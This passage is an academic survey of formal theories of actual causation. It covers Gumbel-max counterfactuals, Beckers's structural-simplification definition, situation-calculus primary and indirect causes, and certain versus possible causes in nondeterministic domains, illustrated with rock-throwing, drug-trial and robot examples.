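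Gumbel-max is appealing because it has a property called counterfactual stability. In the imagined case, the outcome can differ from the actual one only if the change multiplies the new outcome's probability by a larger factor than the actual outcome's. Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000, all equally likely, and changing the prompt doesn't change these probabilities. If the model picked 1 in the actual run, stability means it would also have picked 1 with the changed prompt, whereas a fresh draw would give 1 only one time in a thousand.

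Beckers argues that Gumbel-max also builds in assumptions beyond stability. In an example taken from other researchers, the model had three possible outputs and actually produced B.

| Output | Original prompt | Changed prompt, fresh draw | Changed prompt, Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

Both methods satisfy stability here, but Gumbel-max moves some probability from A to C. According to Beckers, observing B does not support this shift. If the program did use Gumbel noise, however, there is a reason for the shift, because the fact that B was chosen is evidence about the random numbers that would affect the choice between A and C.

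Beckers proposes imposing stability directly, by ruling out the unstable outcomes and making a fresh draw from the rest. This works without access to the sampler, but in the drug trial it does not reproduce the untreated recovery rate of 50%. It implies that without the drug, none of the treated patients who stayed ill would have recovered, because stability rules that out, and half of those who recovered would still have done so. This amounts to 35% of the treated group. An unrestricted fresh draw and Gumbel-max both reproduce the 50%.

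Reusing the noise makes sense if the random numbers are a real part of the system and the question is about that particular run. For example, an engineer might replay a failure from a saved seed, the starting value for a program's random numbers. Reusing the noise also helps in comparing language models, because giving them the same noise reduces the number of samples needed. But providers seldom store the noise or give users access to it, and an answer that depends on it may depend on irrelevant details. Beckers imagines a language model whose sampler takes its seed from the exact time it runs. The model's answer to another prompt could then change if we also suppose that it ran on Wednesday instead of Tuesday.

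A fresh draw is better if the sampling is meant to represent chance and the details of the random number generator don't matter. It is also better for finding counterfactual explanations, which are small changes to a prompt that lead to a very different output. Stability would make these changes harder to find, because it makes outputs close to the original more likely.

For a patient, there is no saved random seed to check. Whether 2/7 or 1/2 is the better answer depends on whether something about her that influenced her recovery with the drug would also have been present without the drug.

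## A definition of actual cause for nondeterministic models

An event can be a cause even when a backup would have produced the same outcome, so the probability that a patient would have stayed ill without a drug is not enough to determine whether the drug caused her recovery. Beckers therefore gives a separate definition of actual cause, which applies to both deterministic and nondeterministic models.

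Many earlier definitions ignore a backup such as Billy's rock, but he thinks few explain why anyone should care what would have happened without the backup, given that it was there. His own explanation starts from the purpose of causal claims, which he takes to be learning causal models and communicating them to other people.

### Learning a model from what can happen

Researchers who have run every possible experiment in every context and seen every outcome that can occur can work out the whole graph if the process is deterministic, but they may not be able to if it isn't. In the drug trial, patients may recover or stay ill whether or not they take the drug. These possibilities fit both a graph with an arrow from the drug to recovery and a graph without one. A single counterfactual would decide between them. If a patient who took the drug and stayed ill might have recovered without it, there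 must be an arrow, because without one her outcome would have stayed the same.

Researchers can't be sure that they have seen every possible outcome. Beckers describes determinism as an extreme form of that certainty, because it implies that running each experiment once is enough and that a different result the second time must be due to a mistake. He assumes only that simpler models are more plausible. A model can be simple because it allows few outcomes or because it has few arrows, each showing that one variable affects another. These two kinds of simplicity conflict, since removing an arrow usually means allowing more outcomes.

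Beckers's default model allows only the observed outcomes and has no unnecessary arrows. Models with fewer arrows remain possible, but the more arrows they lose, the less plausible they become. In the most extreme model, no variable affects another and each can take any value. Learning that an outcome depended on some earlier event rules out every model that has no path of arrows from that event to the outcome. He proposes that a claim of actual causation is the weakest claim of dependence that could rule out this whole range of models.

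### Dependence as "might have been different"

Suppose X = x and Y = y both occurred. On Beckers's definition, Y = y depends on X = x if Y might have been different had X taken some other value x′. This is the but-for test when the model is deterministic; when it is nondeterministic, at least one possible outcome under x′ must differ from y.

Suppose again that Suzy misses, Billy does not throw and the bottle survives. If Billy's aim is a matter of chance, the bottle's survival does not depend on his not throwing according to Lewis's 1973 account, but it does according to Beckers's definition, because the bottle might have shattered if he had thrown.

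In *Three Kinds of Causal Indeterminacy*, Hoffmann-Kolss (2024) gives a third answer for a similar case, in which a man catches a ball that had a 0.97 chance of hitting a neighbour's amphora. She holds that it is indeterminate whether he prevented the damage, with a probability of 0.97 that he did. Under Beckers's condition, he definitely prevented it, and the answer would be the same if the chance had been 0.01.

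Beckers proves that if Y depends on X, a path of arrows leads from X to Y. The proof relies on the actualized refinement, which keeps a variable at its actual value as long as all its direct causes keep theirs. If Y differs in the imagined case, at least one of its direct causes must differ too. The same holds for that cause, and so on back to X, which the intervention changed.

The converse is false. Suppose Z determines whether X equals A or −A, and Y is the absolute value of X. A path leads from Z through X to Y, but changing Z never changes Y. A single arrow, however, runs from one variable to another if and only if the second depends on the first in some experiment that holds all the other variables fixed.

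### Removing arrows

A backup can hide a dependence. Beckers reveals it with a structural simplification, which removes one or more arrows from the model. Three rules govern removing an arrow from Z to Y.

1. No other path from Z to Y may remain.
2. For given values of Y's remaining direct causes, the new equation returns every value that the old one could have returned for any value of Z.
3. The simplification must respect what happened. With Y's remaining direct causes at their actual values, the actual value of Y must be the only one possible, whatever the value of Z.

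X = x is an actual cause of Y = y if Y = y depends on X = x in the original model or in at least one such simplification. Since simplifying never adds arrows, every actual cause has a path to its effect in the original graph.

In the rock example, both children throw and Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before Billy's arrives. The model has five arrows, and only two of them can be removed.

| Arrow | Removable? | Reason |
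|---|---|---|
| Suzy throws → her rock hits | No | Her rock would not have hit if she had not thrown |
| Suzy's rock hits → Billy's rock hits | No | Billy threw, so his rock would have hit if hers had not |
| Suzy's rock hits → bottle shatters | No | Billy's rock did not hit, so the bottle's fate rested on hers |
| Billy throws → his rock hits | Yes | Suzy's rock hit first, so his could not hit either way |
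| Billy's rock hits → bottle shatters | Yes | Suzy's rock was enough to shatter the bottle |

With SH for Suzy's rock hitting and BS for the bottle shattering, removing the last arrow changes the equation for the bottle to

BS = 1 if SH = 1

BS ∈ {0, 1} if SH = 0.

If Suzy had not thrown, her rock would not have hit and the bottle might have survived, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle shatters without it in the original model, and removing either of the two removable arrows cuts the only path from his throw to the bottle.

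Halpern's modified definition gives the same verdicts by considering a case in which Billy throws accurately but his rock does not hit the intact bottle. Beckers's simplified model is odd in a different way, because Billy's rock hits the bottle but the bottle may not break.

If Billy's aim is a matter of chance, no arrow needs to be removed, because without Suzy's throw he might have missed. Likewise, in the example of the two mafia bosses, when Sonny shoots the police chief dead, Corleone's order is a cause because without it Turk might have failed to kill the chief. Barzini's order is not a cause, because Turk never fired. If neither gunman shoots and the chief dies of a heart attack, neither order is a cause. These verdicts match Fenton-Glynn's but require no probabilities.

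The definition also makes each of the two soldiers' shots a cause by itself. Either shot was enough to kill the prisoner, so one can remove the arrow from the other shot.

### When Suzy does not throw

Suppose only Billy throws, and his rock shatters the bottle. Suzy's failure to throw should not count as a cause, and the first rule ensures that it doesn't. The arrow from Suzy's rock to the bottle satisfies the third rule, because Billy's rock was enough to shatter the bottle. If that arrow were removed, the bottle might survive whenever Billy's rock did not hit. A throw by Suzy would have stopped Billy's rock from hitting, so her failure to throw would then count as a cause of the shattering. The first rule keeps the arrow in place because another path leads from Suzy's rock to the bottle through Billy's rock.

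Beckers's earlier definition wrongly counted Suzy's failure to throw as a cause here if the model included her accuracy as a variable with its own equation. In that model, her rock hits only if she throws and is accurate. Under the new definition, one can remove the arrow from her accuracy, so the model no longer determines whether her rock would have hit. The bottle shatters either way, because Billy's rock hits if hers misses. Beckers would rather leave accuracy out and use an equation that allows Suzy's throw to either hit or miss.

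He still uses intuitions about examples to check the definition, although he does not derive it from them. He calls the earlier verdict undesirable, which is a judgement about an example, and he defends the new definition by noting that it agrees with the old one on every example in his 2021 paper.

### Switches

A train that can reach its station by either of two tracks is a harder test. An engineer flips a switch, so the train takes the right-hand track instead of the left, and it arrives at the same time as it would have anyway. According to *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (Beckers, 2026), most writers hold that flipping the switch is not a cause of the arrival.

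His 2025 definition instead counts flipping the switch as a cause if the model has a variable for each track. The train was on the right-hand track, which was enough for it to arrive, so one can remove the arrow from the left-hand track to the arrival. In the simplified model, a train that does not take the right-hand track might not arrive. If the model contains only the switch and the arrival, flipping the switch is not a cause, because the train arrives whatever the engineer does and there is no arrow between the two variables.

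Beckers gives a reason not to treat the majority verdict as decisive. He shows that Andreas and Günther, who have proposed seven definitions of actual causation, changed their minds about what separates switches from preemption. They first relied on the structure of the model, and later on whether the backup was normal or deviant. The later view gives awkwardly different verdicts on two similar cases. Suppose a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. A trainee surgeon then saves the victim, with another supervisor ready to operate. Under Andreas and Günther's later definitions, the shot is a cause of the injury but the operation is not a cause of the survival, because only the second supervisor's readiness is morally normal. Under Beckers's definition, both trainees' actions are causes.

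### When either outcome is possible anyway

In a model of the drug trial without probabilities, patients can recover or stay ill whether or not they take the drug. If the model includes an arrow from the drug to recovery, changing a patient's treatment means drawing the outcome again, and the new outcome could differ from the actual one. The drug is therefore a cause of recovery in every treated patient who recovers, and of continued illness in every treated patient who stays ill. Likewise, going without the drug is a cause of the outcome in every untreated patient.

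If the modeller leaves the arrow out, none of these claims is true, even though both models allow exactly the same outcomes.

Barbero gives a case in which the arrow seems right. Bob has two coins, tosses the first and gets heads. Either coin could have landed heads or tails, but his choice of coin should still count as a direct cause of the result, because tossing the other coin would have been a different toss. When Alice jumps on a distant planet, Bob's toss stays the same, so there should be no arrow from her jump. A list of possible outcomes does not distinguish Bob's choice from Alice's jump, so the modeller has to know whether a change would bring about a new draw.

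This suggests a defence of Beckers's definition that works for a sham pill but not for an effective drug. If the pill has no influence on recovery, the mistake is drawing an arrow from it, and his default model would not contain one. But if 70% of patients recover with a drug and 50% without it in a randomized trial, that is good evidence for an arrow. Once the model includes that arrow, the drug counts as a cause of illness in the 30% of treated patients who stay ill, though most people would say they stayed ill despite the drug.

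Adding a variable sometimes solves the problem. In the earlier example of two strains, patients with the first always recover, and those with the second sometimes recover with the drug but never without it. Once the model includes the strain, the drug is no longer a cause of recovery in patients with the first strain, who would have recovered anyway. It is a cause of recovery in patients with the second strain, and it is not a cause of illness in anyone. If recovery is truly random, though, there is no such variable to add. 1-or-0 possibilities are then not enough to attribute single outcomes, because they don't show that the drug made recovery more likely and illness less likely.

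### Whether causation is dependence after all

Beckers suggests that his definition vindicates the "intuitive but relentlessly discredited idea" that actual causation is counterfactual dependence. He admits that this requires a very broad interpretation of what is possible. For example, Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter because, in this broad sense, the bottle might have survived without it.

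In that sentence, "might" refers to outcomes that a model leaves open, while "possibly" refers to simplified models that could be true if the researchers have not seen everything that can happen. Someone certain of the original equations knows that Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy had not thrown. For that person, the shattering did not depend on Suzy's throw, yet her throw was still a cause. The but-for test therefore still fails as a claim about what would actually have happened. Like Halpern's definition, this definition shows that one can express causation as dependence in a suitably altered model.

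Beckers's 2026 paper makes the label look even less important. Andreas and Günther present their latest definition as an alternative to counterfactual accounts. It again tests whether adding the candidate brings about an outcome that was left open. Beckers proves that a version based on supposing that the candidate did not occur always gives the same verdicts, because an outcome that followed both with and without the candidate would never have been open. He concedes that two definitions with the same verdicts might still differ in what they treat as fundamental, but says that Andreas and Günther have not explained why such a difference should matter. Beckers owes the same explanation for his own claim to have vindicated dependence.

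### Adding probabilities

In 2025 Beckers said he would extend structural simplification to probabilistic models. His later work with probabilities has instead covered counterfactuals and, with Watson, the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. A probabilistic version would need a way to replace a removed cause. One candidate Beckers mentions is a new background variable that takes over the cause's role but is independent of it. Dominik Janzing and colleagues used this method to measure causal influence.

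Adding probabilities to a model would not by itself stop a helpful drug from counting as a cause of illness. Watson and Beckers note that in their models the probability of harm is almost always above zero, even if treatment improves every patient's chance of recovery. If a treatment has no effect and each patient has a 50% chance of recovery with or without it, a quarter of patients count as harmed, because they stay ill with the treatment and would have recovered in a separate draw without it. Watson and Beckers suggest using this level as a baseline when deciding how heavily to weigh harm.

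Another solution is to compare chances directly. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* requires the effect to be strictly more probable in the actual situation than in any alternative where the cause is absent and the chosen circumstances are the same. The drug raises the chance of recovery from 0.5 to 0.7 and lowers the chance of illness from 0.5 to 0.3, so it can be a cause of recovery but not of illness.

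## Finding causes in a recorded sequence of actions

If a log lists every action in order, along with its result, an investigator can say what happened without using probabilities, but still has to work out which actions caused the outcome. Some researchers do this with a logic of actions instead of structural equations.

### Criticisms of structural models

Batusov and Soutchanski (2018) argue in *Situation Calculus Semantics for Actual Causality* that structural models leave out too much of what happened. The models represent a lasting condition, such as a door being open, in the same way as an event, such as someone opening it. They treat an event that did not occur as just another value of a variable. The Halpern–Pearl definition also ignores the order of events, which Batusov and Soutchanski think nobody should discard without a good reason. Khan and colleagues add that it is unclear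 how Beckers's nondeterministic models would represent that order, or properties that become true and later become false.

Another complaint is that the verdict can depend on how someone writes the equations. Gössler, Sokolsky and Stefani (2017) give an example in *Counterfactual Causality from First Principles?* that we can picture as three dials, A, B and C, each set to −1, 0 or 1. One lamp lights when at least two dials agree. A second lights when at least one value appears on no dial, which happens in exactly the same cases. A is at 1 and the other two are at −1, so both lamps are on. Under Halpern's modified definition, A's setting is a cause of the second lamp being on but not of the first. This is because the equations for the second lamp use a separate variable for each missing value, and if one of these is held fixed, changing A can turn the lamp off.

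This example is less damaging if the extra variables stand for real parts. Suppose the second lamp has three detectors, one for each missing value. The detector for 0 is keeping the lamp on. That detector would switch off if someone turned A to 0. So two lamps that always light together can light for different reasons.

Structural models can also represent time. A modeller can use one variable for the bottle being broken at noon and another for it being broken a second later, and make the second depend on the first. Halpern and Peters allow such variables but do not define actual causes for them, as Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026) point out in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*. A modeller can also add variables that record which of two competing events brought about the outcome. Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, think this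 comes close to cheating because it writes the answer into the model. They also find it unclear how many such variables a long history would need.

### The situation calculus

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced the situation calculus in 1969 as a logic for describing how actions change the world, and Raymond Reiter later gave it the form these researchers use. A situation is a history of actions. The initial situation, S₀, is the empty history, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s.

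A fluent is a property that can change from one situation to the next. An action is possible when its precondition holds. Each fluent has a successor-state axiom, under which the fluent is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false. Modellers therefore do not have to list everything that each action leaves unchanged.

In Khan and colleagues' running example, a robot can move between four locations, I₀ to I₃, of which I₁ and I₂ are risky. It starts at I₀ and is not vulnerable. It can take two kinds of action.

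- It can move from one location to another if it is at the first and the two are connected. Only a move to a risky location can make it vulnerable, depending on the environment's reaction.
- It can send a message from a location that is not risky, as long as it is not vulnerable.

The successor-state axioms for the two fluents that change are, in words,

vulnerable after a ↔ a is a move with the reaction "becomes vulnerable", or the robot was already vulnerable

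at j after a ↔ a is a move to j, or the robot was already at j and a is not a move away from j.

Vulnerability therefore never lapses in this example, but being at a location does.

The complete action includes the reaction, so "move to I₂ and become vulnerable" and "move to I₂ and stay safe" are two different actions, each with only one result. Once the record includes the reactions, a definition of cause made for deterministic processes applies unchanged.

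### Primary and indirect causes

Batusov and Soutchanski define achievement causes as the actions that brought about an outcome that was false at the start of the record and true at the end. Khan and Lespérance (2021) restate this two-part definition in *Knowing Why*.

- Primary cause: the action after which the outcome went from false to true and stayed true until the end of the record.
- Indirect cause: if a is the primary cause, take as a new outcome the condition "a is possible, and the original outcome would hold after a". Any cause of this condition, in the record up to a, is also a cause of the original outcome.

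The second part applies again to each new condition. The search stops when it reaches a condition that was true in the initial situation.

In the history below, the robot became vulnerable on its second risky move.

| Step | Action | Reaction | Vulnerable afterwards | Cause of vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends a message from I₀ | Message succeeds | No | No |
| 2 | Moves from I₀ to I₁ | Stays safe | No | Indirect |
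| 3 | Moves from I₁ to I₂ | Becomes vulnerable | Yes | Primary |
| 4 | Moves from I₂ to I₃ | No further effect | Yes | No |

Step 3 is the primary cause because the robot was not vulnerable before it and remained vulnerable afterwards. Step 3 was possible only from I₁, and step 2 had brought the robot there. Step 2 is therefore an indirect cause, even though the robot completed it unharmed. Step 2 required the robot to be at I₀, where it started, so the search ends.

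The message is not a cause, because it did not change the robot's location or anything else that the later moves depended on. The last move is not a cause, because the robot was already vulnerable.

Learning something can also be a cause. In another of Khan and Lespérance's examples, a thief goes to a bank, waits in the queue, sees a customer's PIN, leaves the queue, steals the customer's card, drinks a complimentary coffee and withdraws $500. The causes of the thief having $500 are going to the bank, seeing the PIN, stealing the card and withdrawing the money. Seeing the PIN is a cause because nobody can withdraw money without knowing the PIN.

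Even a complete list of actions may not be enough to identify the causes. In Khan and Lespérance's example, a robot drops a block, quenches it (cools it rapidly, which makes it fragile), picks it up and drops it again, and the block ends up broken. If the block was not fragile at first, it broke on the second drop, and all four actions are causes. If it was fragile from the start, it broke on the first drop, which is then the only cause. A robot that doesn't know whether the block was fragile at the start knows only that the first drop was a cause. It can find out afterwards whether the other actions were causes too by checking whether the block is made of glass, because it knows that only glass blocks were fragile at the start.

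### Using the order of events to settle preemption

The but-for test fails when a backup would have produced the same outcome anyway, but we can still identify the cause from a record of the actions in order. A story about a hacked car, adapted from Khan and Soutchanski's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Actual Root Causes* (2020), shows how.

1. A hacker takes over the car through its wireless connection.
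2. The owner regains control.
3. The owner drives to an intersection where a second hacker is waiting.
4. The second hacker intercepts the key-fob signal and takes over the car.
5. The first hacker attacks through the wireless connection again.

At the end, the hackers control the car. Without the key-fob attack, the second wireless attack would have succeeded, so the key-fob attack fails the but-for test. The drive to the intersection fails it for the same reason. But the key-fob attack is the primary cause, because the owner controlled the car before it and never afterwards. The drive is an indirect cause because the key-fob attack works only at close range. The first wireless attack is not a cause because its effect did not last, and the second is not a cause because the car was already hacked.

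Khan and Soutchanski treat Suzy's and Billy's rocks the same way. The causes are the throw and hit of whichever rock hits first, regardless of who threw first. The record therefore has to list the hits as well as the throws, as Halpern and Pearl's model does, but Khan and Soutchanski don't need to hold anything fixed in an imagined case.

Sometimes nobody knows the order. In the example of the forest fire, either the lightning or the match is the cause, depending on which came first. Batusov and Soutchanski suggest checking every order that fits the story, and they use this idea to connect their definition with Halpern's modified one. They translate a structural model into the situation calculus by treating the calculation of each variable's value as an action. They then give a theorem with two parts:

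- an event is a cause by itself under Halpern's definition if and only if it is an achievement cause in every possible order of calculation;
- an event is part of a cause if and only if it is an achievement cause in at least one such order.

The lightning and the match are each part of a cause, as Halpern also concludes. This result also supports structural models, since it suggests that their conclusions are often the ones that still hold when the order of events is unknown. Both approaches have trouble with simultaneous events, such as the two soldiers' shots. The situation calculus used here allows only one action at a time, so in any single record one shot would have to come first and would count as the sole cause.

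### Achievement causes and counterfactuals

Batusov and Soutchanski define a cause without considering what would have happened in its absence. Khan and Soutchanski wanted to connect this definition with counterfactuals. They first remove an action from the record, along with any later actions that were possible only because of it, directly or indirectly. If the outcome is then false at the end, it depends on the removed action.

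The hacked car shows that causation does not require this kind of dependence. Khan and Soutchanski therefore also use a weaker condition, which requires only that the outcome was false just before the last action in the causal chain and ignores any later backup. They define a cause as a chain of actions that contributed to a lasting outcome, and prove that this definition gives the same causes as Batusov and Soutchanski's.

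The weaker condition adds little, because by definition the outcome was false before a primary cause occurred. We can infer from the condition that the outcome would have been absent if the record had stopped before that action, but not what would have happened if the other actions had gone ahead without it.

Khan and Soutchanski also state that every action on which the outcome depends is an achievement cause. Actions that protect an outcome already achieved are an exception. Suppose someone turns on a lamp and tapes over its switch, and a child then presses the switch without effect. The lamp would be off without the tape, but taping the switch is not an achievement cause because the lamp was already on. Batusov and Soutchanski call such actions "maintenance causes" and deal with them separately.

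Khan, Mehmood and Zilles try a more demanding test for quantities that change continuously, such as temperature. They replace the primary cause, and each backup that would have taken over, with an action that does nothing. They prove that the outcome then disappears, provided the remaining actions are still possible and none of the conditions controlling how the quantity changes held at the start. Like Halpern's definition, this test restores the but-for idea by changing what else happens.

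Liu and Belle's proposal relies more directly on the but-for test. They look for the shortest opening stretch of the record that meets two conditions:

- the outcome is true from the end of the stretch to the end of the record;
- if we remove the stretch and skip any later actions that have become impossible, the outcome is false at the end.

This stretch always contains all the achievement causes, but it may also contain other actions. Suppose a robot picks up block C and then block D, and the outcome is that it is holding at least one of them. Picking up C is the only achievement cause. Liu and Belle count both actions together as the cause, because the robot would still have picked up D if it had not picked up C.

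They admit that their definition can include actions that seem redundant. In one example, a robot picks up and drops a fragile block C, which breaks. It then picks up a sturdy block D, quenches it and drops it, so D breaks too. The outcome to be explained is that at least one block is broken. The cause includes picking up D, even though that had nothing to do with C breaking, because removing that action stops D from breaking later.

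Liu and Belle's definition also includes irrelevant actions at the start of the record in the cause. In the history of the vulnerable robot, the shortest suitable stretch is the first three steps, so the cause includes the message. The definition is better for finding how much of a history we would have to erase to avoid the outcome than for finding which actions contributed to it.

### Too many causes, and too few

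Achievement causes include every recorded action that established a condition the primary cause needed, so a record that starts earlier may contain more of them. If the robot's record began earlier, it might include someone switching the robot on, which would be a cause of its vulnerability. This is not necessarily a fault, since hospital analysts look for the earlier steps that made an error possible, and the definition still excludes the thief's coffee and the robot's message.

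The block that broke on the second drop is a more serious problem. The first drop counts as a cause because the robot could not have picked up the block without first emptying its hand. But the robot needed to pick up the block only because it had dropped it. Without the first drop, the robot would have quenched the block while still holding it, and the block would have broken on the next drop anyway.

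This case also contradicts Khan and Soutchanski's formal claim that no smaller selection of the actions in a causal chain would produce the outcome, because quenching the block and dropping it once would have been enough.

Applying the but-for test to the record as it stood just after the primary cause might exclude the first drop, but it would also exclude an enabling step that had its own backup. The key-fob attack would still count, because the later wireless attack would no longer be in the record. But suppose one burglar disables an alarm, a second presses the same button to make sure, and a third breaks in. Disabling the alarm made the break-in possible, yet it would fail the test because the second burglar would have done it anyway.

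Even in a logic of actions, whether an enabling action counts as a cause can depend on how the modeller describes the actions. In the train and switch example, Batusov and Soutchanski use a single action for passing the junction. The train can perform that action whichever way the switch is set, so flipping the switch is not a cause of its arrival. They present this as an advantage over structural models. But a modeller could use separate actions for taking the left and right tracks, each possible only with the switch in the matching position. Flipping the switch would then enable the train to take the left track, and would be a cause of its arrival.

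The definition can also miss causes, because it counts only actions in the record. The riskiness of I₂ cannot be a cause of the robot's vulnerability, and the owner's failure to install a security patch cannot be a cause of the car being hacked. In the hospital mix-up described earlier, the definition would leave out the resident's failure to challenge the cardiologists. It would also leave out the home-made scheduling system, unless the record went back far enough to include someone installing it.

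## Certain and possible causes when the environment's choices are unknown

The robot's history in the previous section listed how the environment reacted to each move. Often an investigator knows only the moves and that the robot was vulnerable at the end. Several histories then fit the record, and a move may be a cause in some but not others. In *A Logic of Actual Cause for Nondeterministic Domains* (2024), Rostamigiv, Khan and colleagues distinguished actions that were causes whatever the environment did from those that may have been causes, depending on what it did. Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv then developed the idea further.

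### Agent actions and environment reactions

Both papers use the nondeterministic situation calculus, which Giuseppe De Giacomo and Yves Lespérance introduced in 2021. In this theory, an agent action, such as "move from I₁ to I₂", leaves out the environment's reaction, and a system action includes it. The theory assigns no probabilities to the reactions.

Whether the agent can perform an action must not depend on the environment's reaction, and at least one reaction must be possible whenever the agent can perform the action. The environment can therefore affect the result of a move, but it can't stop the robot from attempting one. A model of a robot that may get stuck would include a reaction such as "stays where it is".

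An execution is a sequence of agent actions with one possible environment reaction to each. The same action sequence can have many executions, which form a tree that branches wherever the environment could react in more than one way.

### Causes across all executions

The scenario is now a sequence of agent actions only. The outcome has to be false at the start and true at the end of at least one execution. Within any single execution, the earlier definition of primary and indirect causes still applies. An agent action at a given step is then

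- a certain cause if it is a cause in every execution that ends with the observed outcome;
- a possible cause if it is a cause in at least one such execution.

Only executions that end with the outcome count, because the investigator has observed it. Nothing causes an outcome in an execution where it doesn't occur, so if the other executions counted too, an action could be a certain cause only of an outcome that was bound to follow from the scenario.

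In the robot example, I₁ and I₂ are both risky. The robot sends a message from I₀ and then moves to I₁, I₂ and I₃. Only the moves to I₁ and I₂ can have more than one reaction, so there are four executions, three of which end in vulnerability.

```
Move to I₁
├── becomes vulnerable
│   └── Move to I₂
│       ├── "becomes vulnerable"   A: vulnerable
│       └── "stays safe"           B: vulnerable
└── stays safe
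    └── Move to I₂
        ├── "becomes vulnerable"   C: vulnerable
        └── "stays safe"           D: not vulnerable
```

In A and B, the robot is already vulnerable when it reaches I₂, so the second risky move changes nothing, whatever the reaction. (In B, "stays safe" means only that the move adds no new vulnerability.)

| Execution | Move to I₁ | Move to I₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | Primary cause | Not a cause |
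| B | Primary cause | Not a cause |
| C | Indirect cause | Primary cause |
| D | Excluded | Excluded |

The move to I₁ is a cause in all three remaining executions, so it is a certain cause. It is a cause in C because the robot could move to I₂ only from I₁. The move to I₂ is a cause only in C, so it is a possible cause. The message and the move to I₃ are not causes in any execution.

### What the labels leave out

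As an illustration, suppose that each risky move makes the robot vulnerable with probability 0.1, independently of the other. The probabilities of A, B and C are then 0.01, 0.09 and 0.09, and the robot ends up vulnerable with probability 0.19. Given that it did, the probability that the move to I₂ was a cause is

0.09/0.19 = 0.9/1.9 ≈ 0.47.

The method is the same as for Suzy's and Billy's unreliable throws.

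The move to I₂ would still be labelled a "possible" cause if the risks were very different. If the risk were 0.001 at I₁ and 0.9 at I₂, the move would be a cause with probability 0.999. Swapping the two risks would lower that probability to about 1 in 9,000. An engineer deciding which location to make safe would want to know which case applied.

The term "certain" also covers both direct and indirect causes. With both risks at 0.1, the probability that the robot became vulnerable at I₁ is 0.10/0.19, or about 0.53. In the remaining cases, the move to I₁ was harmless in itself and mattered because it led to I₂. A certain cause also doesn't have to make the outcome likely, since this robot had an 81% chance of staying safe.

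The first move is certain to be a cause because of how the locations are laid out. Suppose instead that a man eats at two food stalls, either of which could make him ill, and he is ill by evening. He could have eaten at the second stall without visiting the first, so neither meal is certain to be a cause. If each stall has a 0.1 risk of making him ill, the probability that the second meal is a cause is still 0.47, but the probability for the first drops from 1 to 0.53.

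A single execution, however unlikely, is enough to turn a certain cause into a possible one. If sending the message could also have made the robot vulnerable, even once in a billion times, then in some execution the message would be the cause and the moves would play no part. Similarly, in Baier and colleagues' account, one unfavourable scheduler can rule out a probability-raising cause. This strictness is easier to defend when the reactions are an opponent's choices and nobody can give them probabilities. When good estimates of the risks exist, an investigator who reports only the labels leaves out a lot of useful information.

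### Working backwards by regression

Regression, a method Reiter developed for the situation calculus, rewrites a question about the end of a history as a question about the initial situation. It removes the last action, uses the axioms to work out what must have been true before that action, and repeats this until no actions remain. For example, the robot is vulnerable after a move to I₂ if the reaction was "becomes vulnerable" or if the robot was already vulnerable.

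Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv extended regression to questions about causes. Suppose a record ends with action a, and we want to know whether action b, at a particular step, caused an outcome. Action b caused the outcome if one of these cases holds.

1. b is the last action, and the outcome was false before it and true after it. Then b is the primary cause.
2. b came earlier, and the outcome was true both before and after a. We drop a and ask whether b caused the outcome in the shorter record.
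3. b came earlier, and the outcome was false before a and true after it. Then a is the primary cause. We drop a and ask whether b caused the condition "a is possible, and the outcome would hold after a".

In execution C, we can check whether the move to I₁ caused the vulnerability. The last action is the move to I₃. The robot was vulnerable before and after it, so the second case applies and we drop it. The last action is now the move to I₂, which made the robot vulnerable. By the third case, we ask whether the move to I₁ caused the move to I₂ to be possible with that reaction. The last action is now the move to I₁. The condition was false before this move, because the robot was at I₀, and true after it, so the first case applies and the move to I₁ did cause the vulnerability.

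When the environment's reactions are unknown, the analysis has to cover every possible execution. Rostamigiv and colleagues do this by translating certain and possible causes into formulas about all executions. If each risky move has two possible reactions, the number of executions doubles with each risky move and reaches 1,048,576 after 20.

Listing every execution is often unnecessary. Once this robot becomes vulnerable it stays vulnerable, so only the move that first made it vulnerable matters. We could therefore sort the million executions into 21 groups, one for each risky move that could come first and one for executions in which the robot stays safe. But finding such a shortcut depends on the system.

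The main theorem about regression guarantees that the method is correct. In the version that Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv prove in *Reasoning About Causal Knowledge in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025), a statement of the permitted form follows from the whole theory if and only if the rewritten statement follows from the description of the initial situation and the axioms that distinguish different actions. An investigator can therefore reason about the initial situation alone and reach the same conclusions as by reasoning about the whole history.

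The theorem sets no limit on the time this takes. The second and third cases each leave another question about causes, so the rewritten statement can double in length with every action unless someone simplifies it along the way. Checking the result may also be hard. The initial description can use first-order logic, which allows statements about all objects of some kind, and no general procedure is sure to finish when a conclusion doesn't follow from such a description.

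### Whether the reaction is itself a cause

In execution C, the robot would have stayed safe at I₂ if the environment had reacted differently. But the reaction is not a cause on its own under either way of recording the history. The cause is the combined action "move to I₂ and become vulnerable" if the history includes reactions, and the move alone if it includes only agent actions.

One reason to leave the reaction out is that the robot's operators can change its route but not how the environment responds, so a list of agent actions gives them something to act on. Another is that the reaction "becomes vulnerable" does little more than describe the outcome. Lewis required a cause and its effect to be distinct events, and this reaction may not be distinct enough from the outcome to explain it.

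But suppose the robot became vulnerable because a hacker waiting at I₂ decided to attack. The attack is distinct from its result, and naming only the robot's moves as causes would leave out the person most to blame. The modeller should then represent the hacker as a second agent with their own actions. Whether the environment's part counts as a cause therefore depends on what "environment" stands for in the model.

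### What an agent can know about causes

In Khan and colleagues' account of causal knowledge, an agent knows something if it is true in every situation the agent might be in, given what it has learned. After an action, the agent has to allow for every possible reaction from the environment. It can narrow the possibilities with sensing actions, which always report correctly whether a condition holds and change nothing but the agent's knowledge.

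An agent that cannot see how the environment reacts can lose knowledge by acting. In the ordinary situation calculus, an agent that knows a fact continues to know it unless an action makes the fact false. Suppose the robot knows it is not vulnerable and moves to a location that may be risky. Even if the move does not make it vulnerable, the robot no longer knows that it is not vulnerable. It does know where it is, because a move changes its location under every reaction.

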